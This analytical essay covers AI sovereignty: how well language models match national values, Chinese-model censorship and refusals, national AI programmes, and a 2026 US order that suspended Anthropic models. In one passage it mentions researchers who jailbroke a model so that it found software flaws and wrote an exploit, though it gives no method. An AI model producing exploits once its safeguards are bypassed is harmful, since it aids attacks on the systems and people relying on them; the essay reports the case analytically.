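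Campaigners on catastrophic risk have their own reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) concludes that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. A Kenyan who has lost money to a voice-cloning scam may be easier to recruit to campaign for controls on AI than one who has read about superintelligence.

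The two sets of concerns conflict over some remedies. A chip quota meant to slow dangerous development in a rival state may also delay a hospital's data centre in Ghana, and a company that withholds a model because it could help hackers also withholds it from the people who defend Nairobi's banks. Governments could reduce these harms by restricting particular capabilities, as Gupta and Reddie propose, and by giving poorer countries supervised access to models that are too dangerous to release.

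## Do foreign models carry foreign values?

Pollsters have rarely asked Indians or Kenyans whether they fear losing control of AI, but researchers have asked AI models hundreds of questions from opinion polls. The claim that foreign models carry foreign values is therefore easier to test than most claims in the debate. Malhotra wrote that a platform's values invariably follow its owners' civilization. If he is right, American models should answer like Americans, Chinese models like Chinese people and Indian models like Indians.

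### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

Most studies rely on the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, work and politics since 1981. Its seventh round, from 2017 to 2021, had 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026). Researchers choose questions that make sense for a model, which excludes those about the respondent's own health. They give the model the same answer options that people had, often asking each question many times because its replies vary, and compare its answers with those of people in each country.

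A single question shows how this works. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, took survey data on whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. They compared Indian and American answers with those of Sarvam-M, a model for Indian languages that Sarvam built on one from the French company Mistral. Without the people who refused to answer (19 percent of the Indians), the results were:

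| | Very bad (1) | Somewhat bad (2) | Somewhat good (3) | Very good (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21% | 14% | 28% | 37% | 2.81 |
| United States | 64% | 19% | 13% | 4% | 1.58 |
| Sarvam-M | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1.01 |

Two averages on this scale can differ by at most 3, so dividing the gap by 3 gives a distance between 0 and 1:

- Sarvam-M to India: (2.81 − 1.01) / 3 = 0.60
- Sarvam-M to the United States: (1.58 − 1.01) / 3 = 0.19
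- India to the United States: (2.81 − 1.58) / 3 = 0.41

On this question, the average American's answer is closer to Indian opinion than the Indian model's is. The calculation gives the same result here as the Wasserstein distance, a common measure in this research of how far one group's answers would have to move along the scale to match another's.

To combine several questions, researchers often use the Inglehart–Welzel map, named after two political scientists, which turns ten survey items into two scores. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the items, which include trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride, and views on abortion and homosexuality. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. If a model sits at (x₁, y₁) and a country at (x₂, y₂), the distance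 between them is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

The map puts all Indians at one point, so it can't show whether a model is closer to Brahmins than to the Ho. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that models tend to represent countries similarly when their people give similar survey answers, but it cautions that this shows agreement with one measure, not with culture in general. People also rarely give chatbots multiple-choice tests, and a model's advice on a family quarrel may differ from its test answers.

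### Western by default

In 2024 Tao and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's GPT models, and all five landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). Telling the later versions to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to those of its people in 71 to 81 percent of cases. The paper also describes a test by Liu and colleagues of seven models on 64 countries, in which the models matched people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and people in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

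Newer models describe other countries' values more accurately when the question names the country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen3.6-Plus on the map's ten items for 40 countries. Each model was asked what share of people would choose each answer, and its ten replies were averaged. When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Placing every country at the centre of the map would have given a smaller average error, 0.40 units. When the question named the country, the average error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24 units.

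The models therefore capture fairly well what Nigerians or Indonesians think, but they seem to use this information mainly when the question calls for it. A Nigerian who asks how to settle a dispute with her father is unlikely to add that she wants the answer most Nigerians would give.

The errors didn't simply follow wealth or closeness to the West. When the country was named, the models placed Iran most accurately (an error of 0.09) and Thailand least accurately (0.40), and they also did badly on Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Three of the four models overstated how much countries value self-expression, and the Chinese model, Qwen, overstated it most.

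### Asking in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese or Swahili

Someone who writes to a chatbot in Hindi might hope for a more Indian answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, using 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages, covering 13 countries. It measured distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

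When they asked in English and mentioned no country, the models' answers were 0.31 to 0.36 away from those of the local population. Part of that gap is unavoidable. Each model gave one answer per question, and one answer can't match a population that disagrees with itself. The changes are more informative:

- **Asking in the local language** brought Gemini 0.012 closer to local opinion and moved the other three slightly further away, Qwen by the most (0.034).
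- **Adding "I am from India"**, or whichever country it was, helped a little. The change ranged from 0.007 further away for Qwen to 0.038 closer for Gemini.
- **Asking how someone from that country would answer** worked best for three of the four models. GPT and Gemini moved about 0.07 closer, and Claude 0.02.

Translation changed the answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but mostly not towards what local people think. Liu and colleagues had found that asking in the local language helped modestly. Neither result suggests that a person can avoid a model's default values by switching to Hindi.

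The predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India, China and Kenya, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues think the last three needed less adjustment, which suggests the default answers were already close to opinion there. The models captured differences in religious belief well but did worse on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust among Indians than they report, and missed the high trust that Chinese respondents express.

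Wedgwood and colleagues asked their questions about Kenya only in English, so their results don't cover people who write in Swahili. There is little evidence on Swahili. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues cite a study by Ochieng and others in which models translated Swahili phrases correctly but misjudged the feeling behind them.

### American and Chinese models on politics

Under Malhotra's rule, a Chinese model should be closest to Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested small models from the United States, Poland and China against survey data for 63 types of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. None did best on its own country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, was 0.436 from the Chinese population on a scale from 0 to 1, further than any other model was from any country. It was by far the smallest of the three, which may explain part of the gap.

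Larger models differ somewhat by country. *From discourse to behavior* (Lü, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared Chinese and American models on social values from the World Values Survey. Both groups favoured social change and trust in other people. Both also leaned against social control, the American models further than the Chinese ones. Lü and colleagues say they can't yet separate the effects of training text from those of each country's society and rules. They also discarded missing answers before comparing the two groups, so their averages leave out any question a model refused to answer.

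The political differences are clearest in refusals. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) asked 25 open models 300 questions in Chinese about overthrowing the state, harming national security or the national image, and separatism. The questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had written for China's content rules. Ito and Takaguchi counted replies with phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model".

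| | Models | Average rate of refusing or hedging | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 17 | 40.7% | 0–67% |
| Japanese adaptations of Qwen | 4 | 11.7% | 0–35.7% |
| Meta's Llama | 4 | 5.8% | 0–21.3% |

Two of the four Japanese adaptations never refused, one refused 11 percent of the time, and the fourth was almost as evasive as the average Chinese model. Some also repeated Beijing's positions. When asked about stirring up division within Taiwan's democratic movement, one replied that Taiwan is "an inseparable part of China".

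The count could be too high or too low. Many of the questions are requests for help with something dishonest, such as distorting history to attack the Communist Party, and a cautious model from any country might refuse. Llama 2 13B refused about a fifth of them. A model can also repeat the official line on Taiwan without using any of the phrases on the list. The questions were in Chinese, whereas a Japanese customer would normally write in Japanese. All four Japanese models had extra training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi couldn't say why the behavior had disappeared in only two of them.

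In *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues looked for subtler signs. Chinese officials practise "information guidance", choosing what people hear as well as what they don't. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of it. They found traces even in versions that outside developers had altered to remove censorship. However, "completely free" is a demanding standard, and a qualitative study can't establish how often an ordinary user would get a guided answer. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which exists to counter foreign influence, funded the work.

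The problem could reach many countries. In the first half of 2025, 39 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, started from Qwen. The licences often don't require a company to tell customers which model its product is built on. In Japan, according to Ito and Takaguchi, some adaptations of Chinese models have entered government-backed projects under the label "domestic base models".

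### Do users change?

A model's bias matters more if it influences the people who use it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Participants wrote short pieces in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

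GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Indians still accepted 25 percent of the suggestions they saw, compared with 19 percent for Americans, and the model supplied about half of the text in their finished essays. Both groups finished roughly a third faster, but each accepted suggestion saved Indians less effort, and they had to edit the suggestions more often.

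The suggestions also made the two groups' essays more alike. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, Indian and American essays averaged 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a small-to-medium effect (0.44 standard deviations). AI moved Indians' writing towards the Americans' unaided style (an effect of 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing towards the Indians' (0.12). A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 91 percent of texts written without AI and 84 percent of those written with it. For the emails, which mentioned few festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent.

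The content changed too. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and honouring cows, while one who used AI wrote about lights, gifts and "joyous celebrations".

These results are good evidence that suggestions change what people write, but weaker evidence that they change people's beliefs or tastes. Two people who each take half their words from the same source will sound alike whatever they believe. Essays also became more similar within each country. The results look more certain than they are, because the significance tests treat every pair of essays as a separate observation although only 118 people wrote them all. Sushi was the favourite food in three essays by Indians with AI suggestions and in none by Indians without them, but Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha admit that such numbers are too small to prove a change in taste.

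Experiments on opinion suggest that deeper change is possible. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha cite one by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted towards its view. But using a model that takes a side is different from using one that keeps suggesting Western foods such as pizza. The cultural influence is weaker on any given day, but it may last for years. An experiment would have to follow regular users and a comparison group for months to show whether the effect adds up.

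### From bias to control

The models' Western lean does not show that Washington or Silicon Valley is deliberately trying to influence Indians. Qwen3.6-Plus, a Chinese model, overstated how much people worldwide value self-expression by more than any of the three American models tested alongside it, and the Communist Party is unlikely to have ordered that. A simpler explanation is that developers everywhere train on an internet full of English, as Yang Xiaotong in effect conceded about DeepSeek.

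Developers' choices shape a model's values, as does its training text. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Rozado, who found that most chatbots lean left on political tests, while the same models are fairly neutral before post-training. Companies choose the instructions and the people who rate answers, so they bear some responsibility for the result. But a company can want its product to sound tolerant and broad-minded without having any plan for India.

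Rules, instructions and sudden changes are better evidence of intent than a model's answers. The Chinese rules that Ito and Takaguchi describe require a model to refuse at least 95 percent of one set of test questions and no more than 5 percent of another, which shows more clearly than any survey score could that the refusals are deliberate. The unauthorised edit that made Grok talk about South Africa was also plainly somebody's decision.

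Even China's rules don't prove an intent to influence people abroad, because they cover services offered to the public inside China. Qwen attracted Japanese developers because it handled Japanese well and its licence allowed commercial use, so the sentence about Taiwan could reach Japan without anyone in Beijing intending it to. But Colville and colleagues give two pieces of evidence for such an intent. Chinese officials and scholars have written that generative AI could help to spread favourable stories about China abroad, and some Qwen models gave guided answers in English that they didn't give in Chinese. The second is stronger evidence, though the models could also have picked up those answers from state media published in English.

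What a government should do depends on where the foreign influence comes from. If the cause is a shortage of Hindi or Amharic text, the remedy is to collect more of it, and foreign companies might help. If a foreign government can order a model's answers changed, a model that scores well this year may not score well next year, so the buyer needs either the right to keep an old version or another supplier.

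### Would a domestic model be fairer?

Indian models have so far represented Indians badly. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues compared six of them with six global models. When the questions were in English and named no country, every Indian model was farther from India on the cultural map than the United States was. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 percent closer to India, but mainly by moving them towards the United States, which lies in the same direction as India from where they started. On 94 questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, Sarvam-M leaned towards the American answers by 22 percent of the maximum possible, more than the Mistral model it was built from.

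On Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M unexpectedly did worse than Mistral's model. It answered 35 percent of the questions correctly, close to the rate expected from guessing among three options, while Mistral's model answered 61 percent correctly. When asked about a guest in India who passes the salt with only her left hand, Mistral's model correctly said this was unacceptable, and Sarvam-M approved. There were only 29 etiquette questions, so the gap amounts to seven or eight answers.

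Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues blame the training data. Several Indian developers had translated English training examples into Hindi, and developers in the Gulf also filled gaps with translated text. The researchers then asked Indians to write essays with Sarvam-M's suggestions. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, the model suggested a barbecue, a custom of the American holiday. Overall, the essays were barely closer to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o (similarity scores of 0.575 and 0.559).

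The largest of the Indian models had 24 billion parameters, and Sarvam has since trained one with 105 billion that might do better. The pattern also appears outside India. Wedgwood and colleagues found that a small version of Jais, the Emirati model, got worse at matching Arab opinion when asked to predict local answers, while all four large foreign models improved. Google's Gemini predicted Arab opinion best in their test, although it often refused to answer in Arabic.

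Developers can change a model's values with little data and computing time. Czolgowski and Iyasele used fewer than 1,200 training examples and under 15 minutes on one processor to retrain a Polish model on the five groups it represented worst. The model moved closer to all five, and the bias they measured fell by 17 percent. But the worst-served groups, which had all been elderly Americans, were now all elderly Chinese. Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the training moved the bias rather than removing it.

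A closer match to public opinion isn't necessarily fairer, either. In the survey, 53 percent of Indians called military rule a good way to govern, so a model that matched them perfectly would speak favourably of it to schoolchildren. Wedgwood and colleagues say that a high score doesn't make a model morally right. Matching the average can also hurt people who differ from it. Fanar's filter, for example, would keep someone from hearing that it was fine to move away from disapproving parents.

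Governments may not want a model that reflects average opinion. Qwen models refused many questions about Taiwan, as Chinese rules require, and a small Qwen model matched ordinary Chinese opinion less closely than American or Polish opinion. A domestic model can evidently follow its government's line without reflecting its people's values. The circulated prompt for Indus, if genuine, would be another example, because it called for pride in the civilizational state and deference to the courts, not for answers that reflect Indian public opinion. Colville and colleagues also point to cases in India, Malaysia and the UAE in which local developers adapted Chinese models to censor material on human rights or to promote a narrower definition of those rights.

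Proof that foreign models are biased is therefore a good reason to want an alternative, but not a reason to trust the domestic one. An Indian who can open both Indus and ChatGPT can compare their answers about Gujarat. That protection disappears if the state requires schools and offices to use its own model.

### The story a model tells about a country

Surveys of values barely measure narrative control, because a model can match Kenyan views on religion and still give a British account of the Mau Mau uprising.

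One part of the study by Daryani and colleagues comes closer, because it tests how models describe change over time. When a prompt named a country but no year, the models' answers best fitted a survey on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models showed only about half to two-thirds of the real movement. They also overstated the change in four countries that had hardly changed, including Russia and the Philippines.

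The models did worst on countries that had reversed course. The six that had done so since about 2000 were India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, that gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal, but only four showed both a sharp turn and at least half of the real movement. None of the four was for India. Claude turned in the right direction at the right time but hardly moved.

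These results give some support to the fear that foreign AI will describe every society as drifting towards the West. But most of the 40 countries did move towards secular values and self-expression, and models that smooth out the exceptions may simply be poor at dates. Qwen, the Chinese model, never showed a sharp reversal for any country, so the results again don't support the suspicion of an American design.

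The direct evidence on political history mostly concerns Chinese models and subjects that Beijing censors. Nobody has run an equally careful comparison on subjects that matter as much elsewhere. Researchers could ask American, Chinese and domestic models about the Gujarat riots, the war in Tigray and colonial rule in Kenya, in several languages, and have historians who disagree mark the answers. They could then test whether people who use one of the models for a year come to remember the events as the model describes them. The Indians in the writing experiment used GPT-4o for only four short pieces, at about three minutes each.

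## Does building national AI reduce dependence, and what does it do to catastrophic risk?

It took one evening in June 2026 to learn that a foreign government could get an AI model switched off around the world, but it could take years to learn whether a foreign chatbot changes how Kenyans remember colonial rule.

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, released a new model on 9 June in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company now needed a licence to offer either version abroad or to any foreigner inside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality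 in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Its older models kept working. Until then, American export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware, as Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*.

### The stated reason and the return of access

An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get round its safeguards. Officials wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The company was Amazon, though Anthropic said Amazon's researchers had tested Fable. They had prompted it to find flaws in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and mostly known, and warned that recalling models over such narrow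 findings would halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic had good commercial reasons to play the danger down, but its view had some support. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, thought the safeguards had worked as intended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit. The government's motive is also in dispute. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a supplier.

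On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. AI researchers use that word for making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, so his wording supports the sovereigntist argument that American models serve American interests.

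### Delhi, Lagos and Doha

India accounts for 5.8 percent of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, more than any country except the United States. The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend* notes that the US order to Anthropic came days after reports that India had joined a select group of countries with access to an earlier Mythos model. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wrote that "globalization is dead and Bharat must find her own way ahead". *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes calls to adopt open-source and Chinese models, and a proposal for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, which is nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget.

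Outlook Business contrasts these calls with Nilekani's view that India should concentrate on applications. The order exposed a weakness in that view, because an application stops working when its model becomes unavailable. But developers can design applications to run on several models, and those who had done so would have lost little in June.

In Nigeria, the cybersecurity consultant Toluwani Akinniyi told BusinessDay that many governments think they have acquired AI when they have only "temporary permission" to use another country's infrastructure. He didn't blame Washington for protecting its interests, and he wanted African governments to protect theirs.

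The Gulf press was more suspicious. *The moral of the Fable* (Rehmat, 2026), a column in a Doha newspaper, called the order a show of American sovereignty over frontier AI. Rehmat noted that the Commerce Department had tested and cleared Fable days earlier and left comparable OpenAI and Google models alone, and that the ban shut out allies who had been using Mythos to find holes in their own networks. The practical effect in the Emirates was modest. Developers lost their newest coding and security tools but could go back to older Claude models, according to tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide*.

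The order shows that Washington has this power and is willing to use it on friendly countries, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. As the Atlantic Council essay on the order notes, few institutions had come to depend on models released that week, and the interruption lasted under three weeks. A national model would not have filled the gap either. An Indian bank using Mythos to look for flaws in its systems could not have got the same help from Sarvam. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying "It is never a good idea to have one option," a lesson that would cost less to act on than building a national model.

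### From chips to rules

An AI service needs chips, a cloud to host them, data, a model, and rules about who may use it. Building a national model changes a country's position in only some of these layers.

Chips are the hardest to replace. Nvidia supplied 52 percent of the infrastructure projects in the count that Joshi cites, and its rivals AMD and Cerebras are American too. G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers for access to American chips. The break was also a condition of the $1.5 billion that Microsoft invested in the company in 2024 for a minority stake and a board seat. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a commentary, concludes that American permission became a precondition for building supposedly sovereign infrastructure. A large enough customer can still negotiate. Saudi Arabia kept Huawei in its 5G network and got American chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

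Relying on one supplier also exposes a government to the supplier's internal problems. When Jensen Huang suddenly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026) warned of significant consequences for the region. I worry more about export licences, since any new chief executive will want to sell chips.

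The chipmakers depend on others as well. Taiwan makes more than 70 percent of the world's advanced chips and gets over 40 percent of its electricity from gas, much of it shipped from Qatar. Qatar also supplies over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. This gives Qatar some leverage, though using it would mean losing income and perhaps Qatar's own supply of chips.

Moloto reports that foreign vendors provide 80 to 90 percent of Africa's cloud services, but this is a rough estimate because it comes from a summary of topics in a podcast. Moving the servers to Lagos would help less than it seems. American export controls apply to both the technology and the company that owns it, so an order could reach a local data centre if an American firm ran it. The US CLOUD Act also lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. A government avoids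 both problems only if it or a domestic company owns and runs the machines.

Poorer countries can gain most for their money by investing in data. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) cites a review which found that only about 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages had meaningful support in language models. Importing processors wouldn't have closed that gap, because nobody had prepared the text. The South African company Lelapa AI trained a model with just 400 million parameters from scratch for isiZulu, Yoruba, Hausa, Swahili and isiXhosa. Lelapa still rents its processors overseas, and works during Silicon Valley's night to get time on them.

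Using AI also creates data, which debates about sovereignty have mostly ignored. If a national oil company runs its trading through a foreign-operated system, its queries reveal production forecasts and hedging strategies. A ministry that asks a chatbot to plan for emergencies reveals which emergencies it expects. Keeping training data at home doesn't prevent this exposure. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, no Gulf state has publicly identified it as a risk, while France's military agreement with Mistral requires the company's AI to run on nationally controlled machines. Preventing this exposure seems to me the best security argument for running a model at home, and it applies equally to a downloaded foreign model and one built domestically.

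Running a downloaded model domestically also prevents a foreign supplier from switching it off. Vota points out that the country then risks missing the next upgrade rather than losing what it already uses, a slower problem that is easier to plan for. Singh and Sengupta say that independence can fade after launch, as developers update a model, retrain it on users' feedback and connect it to outside services. The Emirati model K2 Think was built on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, K2 Think would keep working, but its developers would have to build a successor on something else. Sarvam and BharatGen, which have trained models of their own, are better placed to do without a foreign base model.

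Governments have the most formal authority over rules. The supercomputer that G42 is supplying to India, for example, will operate under Indian data law, but its American chips are also subject to American law. In an Atlantic Council essay, Yasmine Abdillahi recalls that in the 1990s Washington classed strong encryption as a munition, and American companies sold weakened products abroad. The European Union, bargaining as a bloc, won freer access for its members first, and African countries benefited later without having shaped the outcome. Abdillahi wants African governments to negotiate together over access to frontier models, because building their own computing capacity could take five to ten years.

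An order like the one in June would affect a ministry very differently depending on its arrangements:

| What the ministry uses | Could Washington stop it overnight? | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|
| American model over the internet | Yes | Almost everything |
| American model in a local data centre with an American operator | Probably | Model, chips, operator |
| Domestic model on an American cloud | Yes, if the order covered the cloud | Chips, operator |
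| Downloaded foreign model on its own machines | No | Chips, original training, major upgrades |
| Domestic model on its own machines | No | Chips |

A downloaded model protects a country against a sudden cut-off as well as a domestic one does, at a fraction of the cost. For the extra money, a country that builds its own model gets more say over what the model learns, and engineers who know how to train the next one.

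### Choosing how open to be

Singh and Sengupta also offer a way to calculate how much foreign involvement a government should accept. They call this openness, O, and it runs from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full participation in foreign clouds, open models and joint research). The benefits grow more and more slowly as openness rises, as g ln(1 + kO), while the cost of exposure rises steadily, as pO. The government chooses O to make this as large as possible:

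W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

S is the sovereignty index described earlier, α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, and λ is how much it dislikes risk. Setting the derivative with respect to O to zero gives the best level of openness, provided it falls between 0 and 1:

O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Suppose α is 0.5, g and λ are 1, and k is 4. If the cost of exposure, p, is 0.5, the best level is 0.75. If the government concludes from the events of June that p is twice as high, the best level falls to 0.25.

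The large drop shows how one frightening event could justify a sharp turn inward. It also shows a flaw in the formula, which treats all openness alike. The June order made it riskier to rent a closed American model but no riskier to download an open one. A government that cut back on both would be giving up open models, its best protection.

### Sovereignty as a product

If dependence persists in so many layers, it is unclear what governments get when they buy "sovereign AI". Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that the dominant companies have turned sovereignty into a product by selling sovereign clouds, language models and "AI factories", and so get to define what sovereignty means.

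Sovereignty has four meanings in political science: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, exclusion of outsiders from that authority, and recognition by other states. A company can supply one of these and imply that it has supplied them all. For instance, a cloud that stores data domestically gives the government control over what crosses the border but may leave a foreign operator with considerable authority inside the country.

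Yew and colleagues compare this with the Middle East in the early and mid-twentieth century, when American and British oil companies signed concessions that gave them exclusive rights over land. The governments remained formally sovereign while foreign firms controlled the resource on which their economies depended. The companies also presented oil as the key to modernity and national strength, much as Nvidia presents AI. The paper prints a 1942 "War Map" by Esso, now ExxonMobil, next to a map from a 2024 Nvidia investor presentation that closely resembles it.

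Yew and colleagues raise the objection that oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas Nvidia comes to sell a product. They reply that a company's role as seller can hide what it takes in return, such as data. This reply is plausible for a cloud or chatbot company but weak for a chipmaker, which earns its money from the sale.

The comparison with oil concessions is also too hopeful in one respect. By 1980 Saudi Arabia had bought out Aramco's American owners, and it still had the oil. A government that took over a data centre full of Nvidia chips would own machines that age within a few years, and it could not make new ones. But buyers of sovereign AI don't usually sign away exclusive rights, and they can change suppliers, which governments that granted oil concessions could not do.

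Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology a deal actually transfers, and the Gulf's record gives a reason to. After the 2008 financial crisis, Gulf sovereign wealth funds invested heavily in Silicon Valley, but Powers (2026) finds in *Nvidia in the Gulf* that this brought little technology or productive capacity home. Gulf governments have at times acted together through OPEC, the tactic that served them best in oil, but in AI the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building rival infrastructure and bargaining separately.

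The United States also promotes its AI as a way for other countries to gain sovereignty. At the New Delhi summit, White House official Michael Kratsios offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy, and the administration has a programme to export America's "full AI technology stack". In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) argues that the June order undermined these efforts. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led European governments to look for alternatives to American technology, and he expects a similar reaction. By his count, governments in some 46 countries are already funding about 135 sovereign AI projects.

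### More developers and fewer switches

People who put catastrophic risk first have several reasons to worry about those 135 projects. Each new developer is another party that has to accept any shared limit on dangerous models. A government that has staked its prestige on a national model may be reluctant to delay it or let foreigners inspect it. Governments that fear falling behind in an AI race may also cut corners on testing.

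Vota recommends downloaded open-weight models because nobody can switch them off from abroad, but this also means nobody could switch off a model that turned out to be good at designing pathogens. In the encryption dispute of the 1990s, freely available software helped make the American controls hard to enforce. That is encouraging for Africans who want access to AI, but it also suggests that a dangerous open-weight model would be hard to contain. Singh and Sengupta's formula doesn't account for this problem, because its exposure cost falls on the country doing the planning and nothing in it counts harm to anyone else.

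The idea that national programmes are racing one another is mostly conjecture. Most of the 135 projects are far from the frontier, and a Bengaluru company that compares itself with last year's DeepSeek gives OpenAI little reason to hurry. The rivalry that could plausibly lead companies to cut corners is between American and Chinese firms, and it would exist even if India and the UAE had never trained a model.

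The lag is less reassuring about misuse, because a model can be dangerous without being the best. If this year's leading model can find serious flaws in banking software, a national model two years behind may be able to do so in two years, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report show abilities spreading this way, since Kimi could find every flaw that had alarmed Washington. But those flaws were minor, and Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, so the tests provide little evidence about whether the most dangerous skills have spread.

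National developers add less to this danger than one might expect from how many there are. Abu Dhabi's university could adapt Qwen because Alibaba had already released it to everyone. Any harm from making Qwen's abilities available therefore comes from Alibaba's decision, and a version with better Arabic changes it very little. A state would add a new danger if it trained a strong model itself and published the weights, or taught a downloaded model new skills in biology or hacking. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model is worth watching for this reason.

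Restrictions can also push countries towards models that nobody controls. The June order was meant to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, but within two days Indians were calling for a move to open-source and Chinese models. I know of no figures showing that Indian companies acted on these calls. If they did, the order would have reduced Washington's influence over the AI that Indians use.

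Funding is the best-documented connection between sovereign AI and frontier companies. Sovereign investors put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, including $12.9 billion from the Emirati fund Mubadala, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*. Some Gulf capital goes directly to frontier companies, and the giant data centre planned in Abu Dhabi is meant for OpenAI. Gulf governments are speeding up the leading laboratories more by financing them than by competing with them. The size of this effect is uncertain because the laboratories have many other investors.

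### What national expertise adds to oversight

The argument that sovereign AI could reduce catastrophic risk depends more on people than on models. A country with its own experts can test foreign systems before its hospitals and ministries adopt them, notice when something goes wrong, and argue with a company or a foreign government from an informed position.

In the June dispute, Lutnick's department and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable was dangerous. Few governments outside the United States could have checked for themselves, and those without testers had to believe one side or the other. Amazon's researchers, who worked for neither, found the bypass after the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. More testers find more problems, even if people then argue about how serious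 those problems are, as they did here.

Britain's part in that testing is also the best evidence that a state doesn't need a national model to oversee AI. Its institute examines other developers' models without building its own. To do this, it uses skilled staff, computing power and early access that companies are willing to give. Training a national model can produce only a few such staff. Sarvam's core group was small, and its members work for a company that needs them. A government mainly concerned with safety would do better to hire testers directly and give them some of the processors it had bought for national champions.

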